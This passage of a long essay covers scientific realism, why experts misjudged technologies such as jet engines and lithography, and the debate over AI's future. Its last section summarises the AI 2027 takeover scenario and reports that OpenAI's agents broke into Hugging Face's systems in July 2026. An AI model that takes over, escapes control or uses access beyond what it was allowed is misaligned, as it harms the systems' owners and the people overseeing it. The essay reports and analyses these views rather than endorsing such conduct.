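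Laudan guessed that for every highly successful theory whose main terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen successful ones whose main terms do not. He also noted that theories about real things often fail. Chemists largely abandoned atomic theory in the eighteenth century, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for about thirty years.

But even if Laudan's ratio is right, success could still be good evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* gives an example in which 1 theory in 50 is true, all true theories succeed, and 5% of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones succeed. Most successful theories are therefore false, yet a theory's success raises the probability that it is true from 2% to 29%. The assumption that true theories always succeed is too generous, given Laudan's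 examples, but if only half of them succeeded, the probability would still rise to about 17%.

Others have questioned Laudan's choice of examples. Moti Mizrahi picked 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accept 72% of them and have abandoned 15%. This doesn't settle much, because Laudan's argument is a reason to doubt the theories that scientists now accept.

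Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed a better reply, which asks which parts of a theory produced its success. Fresnel's bright spot appears because waves passing the edge of the disc all travel the same distance to the centre of the shadow, where they reinforce one another. The prediction requires waves but does not depend on what the waves travel through. Physicists kept the wave part of the theory.

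In *Pyrrhic Victories*, Stanford (2003) objected that such replies do too little to support realism. Realists today use current physics to decide both which parts of Fresnel's theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that the two lists match. Fresnel's contemporaries could not have used this method to discover that physicists would abandon the ether. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations later replaced Fresnel's account of light, considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

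Psillos answers that scientists can sometimes identify the successful part in advance. Before Einstein, astronomers had calculated that the pull of the other planets turns Mercury's orbit by 531 arcseconds per century, and that about 43 more remained unexplained. Einstein could therefore keep Newton's law as a good approximation and explain the remainder. This one case supports Psillos's claim, but it doesn't show that scientists can usually tell which parts of a current theory will last. Realism is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why past theories worked than as a guide to which parts of current theories to believe.

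### Keeping the equations

In 1989 John Worrall proposed a version of realism that he thought could accommodate both Putnam's argument and Laudan's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes his main example. Fresnel assumed that light was a vibration in a solid ether and worked out how much of it a surface reflects and how much passes through. In Maxwell's theory light is a changing electromagnetic field, but the equations for reflection are the same. Both theories imply that ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that strikes it head-on. Worrall concluded that successful theories get the structure of the world right, meaning the relations between things, even when they are wrong about what the things are.

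Henri Poincaré said much the same in 1900. He thought that "motion" and the later name "electric current" were only images of the same thing, and that people could know only the relations between things.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a serious objection to structural realism. Any seven people can be put in an order, so saying only that some relation orders seven people tells us only that there are seven of them. To say more, we would have to name the relation, such as height or age. Similarly, a physicist who claims only that unseen things have some structure that fits the observations has claimed little more than that there are enough of them. Structural realists therefore need to say which relations they mean, and that requires some knowledge of the things related. Their view also fits optics better than subjects with few equations.

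### How Perrin counted molecules

In 1900 many physicists and chemists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin changed most of their minds by measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen.

One of Perrin's methods used tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out, and Perrin reasoned that the grains should behave like a miniature atmosphere. As the encyclopedia article *Jean Baptiste Perrin* explains, the concentration of oxygen halves over about five kilometres. If the concentration of the grains halves over a height a billion times smaller, each grain must be a billion times as heavy as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for the water's buoyancy.

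A grain is large enough to weigh indirectly. If its weight in water corresponds to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, an oxygen molecule has a mass of 5 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain 6.4 × 10²³ molecules.

Perrin also measured how far the grains wander. They jitter constantly, which is called Brownian motion, and in 1905 Einstein had explained this as the effect of molecules hitting them from all sides. His theory gives

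N = RTt / (3πηr⟨x²⟩)

where N is Avogadro's number, R the gas constant, T the temperature, t the time, η the viscosity of the water, r the radius of the grain and ⟨x²⟩ the average squared distance it moves in one direction. For a grain with a radius of 0.2 thousandths of a millimetre, the typical distance after 30 seconds is about 8 thousandths of a millimetre. If matter were continuous, N would be infinite and the grains would not jitter at all.

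Physicists also estimated Avogadro's number without using grains. They counted the alpha particles that radium gives off. Each becomes a helium atom, so they could divide the count by the volume of helium collected. Another estimate came from the blue of the sky, because the amount of sunlight that air scatters depends on how many molecules it contains. In *Atoms*, Perrin (1916) compiled thirteen values from these and other methods. They ranged from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

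Many of the leading sceptics changed their minds, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had tried to build chemistry without atoms. Even Poincaré accepted in 1912 that atoms were real.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 2009 that Perrin had shown how to measure the quantities in the atomic theory but had not proved that atoms exist. A number can appear in many formulas without being a count of anything, but the radium experimenters counted particles one by one. If there were no molecules or atoms, there would be no obvious reason for that count to agree with a calculation based on the jittering of resin grains.

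### When agreement counts

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if the methods would not all make the same error. Suppose a result is ten times as probable if molecules exist as if they don't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. Three such results with independent errors have a combined ratio of 1,000. If the second and third only repeat an error in the first, the combined ratio is still 10.

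Partly shared errors do a surprising amount of damage. If n measurements have the same typical error s, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The average of thirteen independent measurements has 28% of the error of a single one. If the errors of each pair of measurements have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 73%, and adding more measurements could not bring it below 71%.

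Perrin's two methods with grains were not fully independent, since both required the grain's radius, but an error in the radius would have affected them differently. If he had overestimated it by 10%, he would have overestimated the weight of a grain by 33%, and the miniature atmosphere would have given a value of N about 25% too low. Brownian motion would have given a value only 9% too low. Agreement between them was therefore also a check on the radius. It did not rule out other errors, and Perrin's 1908 value from Brownian motion, about 6.7 × 10²³, was 11% too high.

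Robert Millikan later made a more precise measurement with charged oil drops, which gave 6.064 × 10²³ in 1917, with a stated uncertainty of 0.006 × 10²³. The modern value differs from his by seven times that uncertainty, mainly because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same figure would have confirmed his mistake. Physicists found the error in the 1930s, after measurements with X-rays and crystals, which did not use the viscosity of air, gave a different answer.

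### Knowledge from a perspective

Perspectival realists agree that there is a world to get right, but hold that every description of it is made from some point of view. Ronald Giere's *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) starts from colour vision. Most people have three types of colour receptor, but some have two. A tomato may stand out sharply from its leaves to someone with three, and hardly at all to someone with two. Neither is mistaken, and it makes no sense to ask how the tomato looks apart from any viewer, but what each person sees still depends on the tomato as well as on their receptors.

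Giere thought that theories, like instruments, represent only certain features of the world. A CT scan of a head shows how dense the tissue is, while a PET scan can show how much sugar it is using. He concluded that scientists can say what the world is like according to a well-tested instrument or theory, but not what it is like apart from all of them.

Michela Massimi, in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), addresses the harder problem that scientists often use models that seem to contradict one another. Physicists have treated the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, which helps explain how it splits. They have also treated its particles as moving in separate orbits, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are especially stable. Massimi thinks such models help scientists find out what is possible and need not be complete pictures. She also holds that scientists can use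 one perspective to check whether claims made from another still meet that other perspective's own standards. For example, Newton's followers wanted to predict the motions of the planets accurately, and an astronomer who accepts Einstein's theory can show where Newton's theory fails to do so.

Anjan Chakravartty objected that Giere's perspectival realism is ordinary realism, since it is a fact that tomatoes reflect light that affects different kinds of eyes differently. Giere could answer that this description comes from the perspective of optics and physiology. That is true, but tomatoes reflected the same light before anyone had a science of optics. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how much people can claim to know, and much less over what exists.

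### Objectivity through criticism

Helen Longino located objectivity in communities instead of individuals. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. For example, anthropologists who assumed men's hunting drove human evolution took ancient chipped stones as evidence of hunting. Others assumed women's gathering was more important and took the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. People rarely notice their own background assumptions, so they need critics who do not share them.

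Longino set out four conditions that a community should meet:

- It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members respond to criticism, so that what the community believes changes over time.
- Its members share some public standards, which critics can appeal to.
- Qualified members have equal intellectual authority, so nobody's view prevails because of political or economic power.

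The more fully a community meets these conditions, the more objective it is. But it can meet all four and still be wrong, as physicists were when they accepted Millikan's figure. Critics with different assumptions and methods are valuable for the same reason as independent measurements.

Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison showed in *Objectivity* (2007) that the ideal of objectivity has changed over time. Eighteenth-century naturalists drew an idealised plant and left out the flaws of particular specimens. In the nineteenth century, scientists came to admire images made with as little human interference as possible, and in the twentieth many gave trained judgment a larger role again. The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as perfectly symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he saw that they were irregular and realised he had been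 discarding irregular splashes as accidents.

This history weakens the idea that objectivity is one timeless standard, but it gives no reason to doubt that Worthington's photographs recorded particular splashes better than his drawings did. People invented the newer standard at a particular time, but it still exposed a real mistake.

### Where the positions differ

| Position | Are there facts independent of frames? | Can evidence decide between frames? | Can a frame be improved? |
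|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | The world stays the same, but nobody can say what is "really there" apart from a theory | It can persuade people who share values such as accuracy, but it does not force a choice | Yes, by solving more puzzles |
| Rorty | The world causes beliefs whatever people say, but only descriptions are true or false | It settles sentences within a vocabulary, not the choice of vocabulary | Yes, as a tool for people's purposes |
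| Hacking | Yes for electrons, but some facts about people depend on how experts classify them | Only within a style of reasoning, since each style sets its own standards | Yes, by adding questions that people can answer, though he avoided ranking styles |
| Realist | Yes | Yes, especially through surprising predictions and independent measurements | Yes, by getting closer to the truth, or at least to the right structure |
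| Perspectival realist | Yes, but people can describe them only from some perspective | Often, when people can check one perspective's claims from another | Yes, by meeting its standards better and withstanding checks from other perspectives |

All five positions allow that people can improve their frames. They disagree most about whether evidence can decide between frames. Perrin's work poses a problem for Kuhn and Rorty on this point, because Ostwald had a programme for doing without atoms and measurements led him to give it up within a few years. Kuhn and Rorty could reply that Ostwald and Perrin already agreed about thermodynamics, microscopes and what counts as a good measurement, so their dispute was much narrower than the one between Aristotle's physics and Newton's. If so, how far evidence can settle a dispute depends on how much the two sides already agree on.

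## What the history of technology shows about experts' frames

Engineers have dismissed machines that flew within twenty years, and have announced the end of others that kept improving for decades. Engineers who work on the same kind of machine usually agree about the physics and what counts as a good measurement. If evidence settles disputes among people who share that much, such mistakes should not last long. Historians and management researchers often blame frames for them. Many of the forecasts included figures and dates, so they are easier to check than Kuhn's examples.

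### Paradigms, anomalies and frames in engineering

The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's paradigms to engineering in *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* (1982). He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected problems with selected scientific principles and materials. Engineers who share a paradigm improve their product along a fairly predictable path, which Dosi called a trajectory. He thought paradigms have a strong "exclusion effect", because engineers put their effort and imagination into some directions and become blind to others.

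In Kuhn's account, a crisis begins when something goes wrong, but the historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that engineers may abandon a technology that still works well. He called the trigger a presumptive anomaly, which arises when science implies that the present machine will fail under future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better. Propeller aircraft were improving every year around 1930, but aerodynamics gave engineers reason to expect trouble at speeds that no aircraft had reached.

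Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash applied the idea of "technological frames" to office software in a 1994 article of that name. They meant the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people in an organisation use to understand a technology, and they asked what happens when these differ between groups. They studied a large consulting firm that had bought Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. The firm's technologists expected it to change how consultants worked together, but many consultants treated it as a personal tool, rather like e-mail. Consultants also had to charge their hours to clients, so they had little reason to spend time learning a new program, whatever they thought it was for. In most of the cases below, it is similarly difficult to separate what people believed from what suited them.

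### The jet engine

In 1923 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, published Buckingham's *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, which assessed an engine that compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives the aircraft forward by expelling the hot gas. According to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of jet research at the NACA's Langley laboratory, Buckingham calculated that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine with the same thrust. He saw "no prospect whatsoever" that the jet would be of practical value, even to the military.

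The physics was sound. A jet throws a little gas backwards very fast, while a propeller pushes a lot of air more gently, which wastes less energy at low speeds. The largest share of the jet's mechanical energy that can go into moving the aircraft is roughly

2v / (v + w)

where v is the speed of the aircraft and w is the speed at which the gas leaves it. If the gas leaves at 1,250 miles an hour, the share is 33% at 250 miles an hour, the highest flying speed anyone then had in view. At 500 it is 57%. Propellers do far better at 250, but they lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the tips move faster than the aircraft does. Buckingham also assumed that an aircraft turbine would be as huge and heavy as the ones in industrial plants. *Exploring Unknown Technology* locates his error in these assumptions and finds none in the analysis he built on them.

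Langley's researchers adopted his conclusion. In the later 1920s a naval supply officer, Sidney Vaughn, proposed a gas-turbine jet, and the laboratory asked several of its staff to review the idea. Two engine specialists, Carlton Kemper and William Joachim, rejected it as too heavy and inefficient. Eastman Jacobs, who worked on aerodynamics, replied that nobody had the data to judge its efficiency and recommended simple tests. The engineer in charge, Henry Reid, sided with the engine specialists.

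This is unusually good evidence of a frame, because people with different training judged the same proposal at the same time. It also fits Constant's account, since people trained in aerodynamics did most of the work that led to the turbojet elsewhere. But there were only three reviewers, and Vaughn's design may have deserved rejection, since one of Joachim's objections was that its method of compressing air was thermodynamically impossible. Reid also allowed that jets might have an advantage in very fast military aircraft, but he had more urgent work, because American airlines were then trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 miles an hour.

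In 1939 Jacobs had a colleague redo Buckingham's calculation for speeds around 500 miles an hour. Six of the laboratory's leading engineers met to discuss the result in April 1940 and agreed that jets were now worth testing in an experiment. One of them, Kemper, had rejected Vaughn's turbine about twelve years earlier, but changing one number in the calculation was enough to change his mind.

They then spent until 1943 on a hybrid in which a piston engine drove a fan inside a duct. Secrecy explains more of this than attachment to the piston engine does. A German turbojet had flown in August 1939 and a British one in May 1941. The head of the American air force knew about the British engine and arranged for General Electric to copy it, but Langley heard nothing definite until the summer of 1943.

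### The limit that kept moving

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer, a process called optical lithography. Smaller features make faster chips, so it matters how fine a line the machine can print. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Rebecca Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and traced why its experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977.

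They reasoned from a standard formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k depends on factors such as coating quality. Experts took k to be about 1 and thought NA could not go much above 0.167. They also doubted that the machines could use wavelengths much below 240 nanometres. These assumptions gave a limit of about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and the experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

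Two arguments supported the figure of 0.167. First, the leading machines focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to build mirror systems with a larger aperture. Second, larger lenses have a shallower depth of focus, the distance the wafer can move before the image blurs, which equals 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Chipmakers wanted this depth to be three times the smallest feature. With k at 1, the wavelength cancels out, leaving a maximum NA of 0.5/3, or 0.167. The two arguments seemed to confirm each other, but both described how people made chips at the time, not a law of nature.

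All the numbers that had been assumed to be fixed then changed. New machines used glass lenses instead of mirrors. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the business in the early 1980s and built lenses that the industry had thought impossible. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature, which raised the maximum NA to 0.5. Better coatings and process control lowered k.

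| Case | Wavelength | NA | k | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 microns |
| Limit predicted around 1978 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 microns |
| Larger lens, after chipmakers accepted less depth of focus | 240 nm | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| The same lens with the best k in laboratories by the early 1990s | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |
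| Later machines with water between lens and wafer | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.04 microns |

By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years, but they were wrong again. Griff Resor said that a later industry plan to use optical lithography only down to 0.13 microns "didn't last long". SemiWiki called X-ray lithography a dead end, pursued mostly because of the false assumption that light could not print below 0.25 microns, and noted that optical machines went on to make the "14-nanometre" generation of chips (a trade name, as the features are larger). Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, began to take over the finest layers in mass production only around 2019.

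The forecasts were wrong because nobody in 1978 could have known what Nikon and Canon would build. But that doesn't explain why experts called 1.4 microns a limit of the technology itself, when it was only the limit with the lenses and customers of 1978. Henderson attributes this to years of small improvements, which had made facts about lenses and customers so familiar that nobody stated them as assumptions. People with other backgrounds did not share those assumptions, and Nikon and Canon made money by ignoring them.

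In a 1990 article with Kim Clark, Henderson gave a more direct example. Engineers at Kasper, a leading American maker, examined a rival machine from Canon and concluded it was a copy of their own. Canon had changed how the parts worked together, which made its machine much more accurate, but Kasper's engineers compared the machines part by part, as they were used to doing. They had the machine in front of them, so a lack of data doesn't explain their mistake, and a firm that is losing customers has a strong incentive to find out why.

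Incentives may have influenced the wider forecasts. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, and companies selling the alternatives had obvious reasons to say that optical lithography was finished. But many of the people Henderson interviewed built optical machines for a living and had little to gain from believing that. Supporters of the alternatives were also right that their methods could draw very fine lines, the point they stressed most. Fabian Pease recalled that electron beams were already drawing lines finer than 100 nanometres in 1960. But electron beams were too slow for mass production, and X-rays needed fragile masks and expensive sources.

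### Polaroid and the money in film

Polaroid sold instant cameras at or below cost and made its money on the film. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used the company to argue that managers' understanding of the world directs what their firm searches for and learns to do. The case is useful because Polaroid had the technology. Michael Davies, in *Polaroid*, a set of lecture slides drawing on their study, puts digital imaging at more than 40% of the company's research spending by 1989. According to Gavetti's later account in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, the digital group had a working prototype of a one-megapixel consumer camera by 1993, possibly the first, but senior managers believed that profits came from film and would not commit to it. Polaroid's first digital camera went on sale in 1996 for about 3,000 dollars or more,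 and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

The digital group and the senior managers worked in the same company and knew about the same prototype, but they disagreed about its value. A member of the digital group recalled executives asking why they should want a margin of 38% when they could get 70% on film. Executives who asked that question understood the digital business and disliked its lower margin, even though the disagreement looks like two frames giving the same evidence different meanings.

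They were also partly right. When Polaroid ranked second to Sony in digital camera sales, its chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, said in InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid* that there was very little profit in selling cameras. Other companies found the same, and phones later destroyed most of the market for cheap digital cameras. But DiCamillo wrongly concluded that the profit in digital imaging would come from printing materials. Most people turned out to be happy to look at photographs on a screen. The old business model is a natural explanation for that mistake, but hope is another, since Polaroid had little else to sell.

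### Scenarios that were not forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes long-range scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In 2010 its central scenario had about 180 gigawatts of solar panels installed worldwide by 2024. The world reached that total around January 2015 and had about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. In edition after edition, the central scenario showed yearly installations staying roughly level, while actual installations grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 100 in 2017 and more than 400 in 2023.

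The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts, so a reader who treats the central one as the agency's best guess is misusing it. That scenario showed where existing policies and announced plans would lead, so that governments could decide whether to change them. Many governments did strengthen their support for solar power, and a scenario that leaves out such changes will project too little solar power even if no one misjudged anything.

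This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the IEA also publishes shorter-range figures that it does call forecasts. In *Renewables 2017*, its main forecast for solar capacity in 2022 was 740 gigawatts, but the actual figure was more than 1,000. As usual, the forecast was too low, though the error was much smaller than in the 2010 scenario, which covered fourteen years instead of five.

Random forecasting errors should be too high about as often as too low. When the errors keep going the same way, some assumption is probably surviving each revision. Here the assumption seems to have been that growth would level off once the known policies had taken effect. In fact, cheaper solar panels led to more installations, which made panels cheaper still. The figures don't show whether the modellers believed this assumption or inherited a method that contained it. Greenpeace's scenarios from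 the same period came closer to what happened, so a better forecast was possible from public information. But Greenpeace may not have understood the market better, because an organisation that campaigns for solar power might have published high figures anyway.

### Early AI and the excess of optimism

Experts' frames made them too cautious about lithography and solar power, but AI's founders were too optimistic. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original predictions and read them in context. He dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years; it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off explosive growth in science would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to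 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

One assumption behind the optimism was that chess held the key to intelligence in general. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the first researchers expected to find a few great principles in chess and then apply them to everything else. The researchers largely overlooked the fact that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Without that assumption, progress in chess programs was evidence only that computers were getting better at chess, not that they were progressing towards human-level AI.

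Others looked at the same work and disagreed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long report attacking the field's methods. Muehlhauser had expected little from a critic who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but he found the report largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers at the time rarely responded to it, and when they did, they often misdescribed its arguments.

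Money may also have contributed. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in 1982 that when funds were hard to get, the field had locked itself into exaggerating more and more. The hype was also less widespread than its reputation suggests. Simon's much-quoted claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep the advantage in many jobs. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Most early papers made no prediction at all, so a collection of quoted predictions mainly represents the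 people who liked making predictions.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody collects

All these stories come from people who knew how events turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who read that the British had won put it at about 57%. Other groups also gave higher odds to whichever outcome they had been told was true. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still gave inflated estimates.

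Hindsight of this kind makes an expert's error look like blindness, because readers assume the right answer was visible at the time. Muehlhauser admits that hindsight limits his own praise of Dreyfus, since he will never know what he would have thought of the 1965 report without knowing the next fifty years of AI history. The best protection is a record made before anyone knew the outcome, such as Langley's reviews of Vaughn's proposal or the published limits for lithography. Much of the evidence about Polaroid, by contrast, consists of what people remembered after digital photography had replaced film.

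Selection is a more serious problem. Suppose a laboratory rejects 100 proposals for new engines, of which 95 would never have worked. Historians will write about the other five, so every story will show experts rejecting a good idea. To find out whether a frame distorted the experts' judgment, someone would have to check whether they judged all 100 proposals less accurately than people with different training. Nobody has done this for any of the cases here.

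Gavetti presents Kodak, alongside Polaroid, as a firm whose old beliefs made it slow to adapt. But Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined half a century of internal documents, speeches and annual reports and found limited evidence of inertia. Kodak spent heavily on digital research, sold several digital products and set up separate units to develop them, yet still went bankrupt. Bankruptcy alone therefore can't show whether a company's managers failed to see what was coming or saw it and had no good way out.

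Lithography is the strongest case under these tests. The forecasts are on record, they failed repeatedly over decades, some of the forecasters had nothing to gain from being right, and outsiders with different experience did better. The Langley reviews are still a small example of training affecting which questions people think are worth testing, but secrecy explains the laboratory's failure to build a turbojet during the war, so that failure doesn't count as evidence. The early AI forecasts are evidence that an assumption about chess misled some prominent people, but they are poor evidence about the field as a whole. The solar figures show a persistent assumption, though it may have been part of a method rather than of how anyone saw the technology. Polaroid, though popular in management schools, is the weakest case, because belief and self-interest both favored the same decision and part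 of the belief was true.

Even the best of these cases supports only the milder claims about frames, that they direct attention and determine what evidence means. The assumptions behind the 1.4-micron limit were numbers in a formula, and anyone could have listed them and asked which came from physics and which from current practice. The same distinction matters when comparing lithography with the jet engine. Constant's engineers and Henderson's experts both used physics to predict that an established technology would reach its limit. Constant's engineers were right about propellers, since no engineer can change the speed of sound, but the lithography limit depended on lenses, coatings and customers, all of which could change, so Henderson's experts were wrong.

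### Who is most certain

The people closest to a technology may be less confident in it than others who are committed to its frame. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew how many judgments had gone into an accuracy figure and had some doubts about it. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures were much more certain. Opponents, such as people who favoured bombers, were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips at the committed users, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

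He offered it as a rough sketch based on his interviews, without measurements, and it does not hold everywhere. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers and reported in 2005 that some model builders were less alert to their models' weaknesses than the trough implies. They had invested years in the models, and each also used parts that other people had written.

Her point may help explain the earlier cases. The lithography experts built the machines, which by MacKenzie's account should have made them cautious, yet they were sure that lenses could not get much better. Most of them did not design lenses. They regarded optics as a mature science and took its limits as given, so on that question they were in the same position as MacKenzie's officers. Langley's engine staff likewise relied on Buckingham's figures without having worked them out themselves. If this is right, an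 expert can be cautious about the numbers they produce but confident about those they take from others, even within the same forecast.

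## Why AI experts read the same evidence differently

Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out about two weeks apart in April 2025. One expects AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. The other is a story in which AI systems may take over the world by 2030. Their authors follow the same research and have debated each other in public. Unlike the lithography experts, who agreed about what kind of machine they were improving, these authors disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reduced the dispute to whether AI is normal.

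### Two worldviews from one month

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the first view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" to argue that people should stop thinking of it as something like a separate species. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Their argument, restated in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, relies on a long chain of causes between a more capable model and a changed society. Developers have to improve models and turn them into products, then people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the problems caused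 by failing to modernise it are plain.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They don't expect it to produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), because the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems, where better designs can't remove them. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

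The second account, *AI 2027*, is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, summarised it as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. In the story, a company uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, so each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last. It also has an alternative ending in which people slow down and keep control.

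The takeover depends on the claim that training gives AI systems goals. Early language models learned to predict text, and many people concluded that such systems have no goals. Alexander restated the *AI 2027* answer in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which he wrote after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Companies want agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, so they also train models by rewarding success at things like coding and games. On his account, this gives a system the goals of succeeding at the task, repeating whatever worked before, and gaining abilities that make success more likely. If the system becomes capable enough, people may be an obstacle to those goals.

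### How the two sides talk past each other

Alexander wrote a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought he mostly talked past them. They say this happened because the parts of a worldview depend on one another, so a sentence from one worldview looks foolish when read from within the other.

One of their examples is a dispute about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. Alexander replied that humans on the African savannah faced no pressure to become the best possible forecasters, so there is no reason to think we have reached the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about trained teams with good data and simple software, not a biological limit. They think such teams already get nearly all the accuracy that the available information allows. After several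 readings, they still couldn't work out where Alexander disagreed with them. This is close to the breakdown of communication that Kuhn described, but a few sentences of explanation clear up most of it, and both sides can check the prediction whether or not they accept the evolutionary argument.

They also disagree about which questions are cruxes, meaning that the answers would change somebody's view of the main issue. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They reply that it isn't one for them, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. So it is a crux for them as well, even if they consider it unlikely to happen.

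Narayanan and Kapoor say that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045, because they think politics and institutions could lead to very different futures and that detailed scenarios make sense only within the worldview behind *AI 2027*. That is a fair reason for saying little about 2045, but their answer about 2027 is a forecast that events can refute.

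Experts also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Those who think it is spreading at record speed often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in its first two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early adopters, and that the total had apparently grown only to 200 million a year later. They make a similar point about a survey that found most American doctors used AI. That figure includes tasks like transcribing notes, while the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to about 12% in a year. Part of this disagreement is over the word "adoption", which can mean having access to a tool or relying on it at work. The two sides could settle that part by saying which they mean and measuring it.

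### Three questions that engineers can't settle alone

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the wider debate to assumptions about history and technology. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Each camp has a strong and a weak form. A strong transformationalist regards the transformation as inevitable and a weak one as likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts of their own, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully do so. Fisher and Severini think everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, if only by assumption:

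- Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they know if they had?
- How far back and how far ahead is it reasonable to look when predicting technology?
- Will innovation speed up, keep a steady pace or slow down?

On the first question, philosophers such as John Searle have doubted that a computer could have a mind. This doubt has limited bearing on *AI 2027*, because a system that does the work of an AI researcher would speed up research whether or not it understood anything. The second question divides the camps more clearly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a curve of increasing order that begins at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

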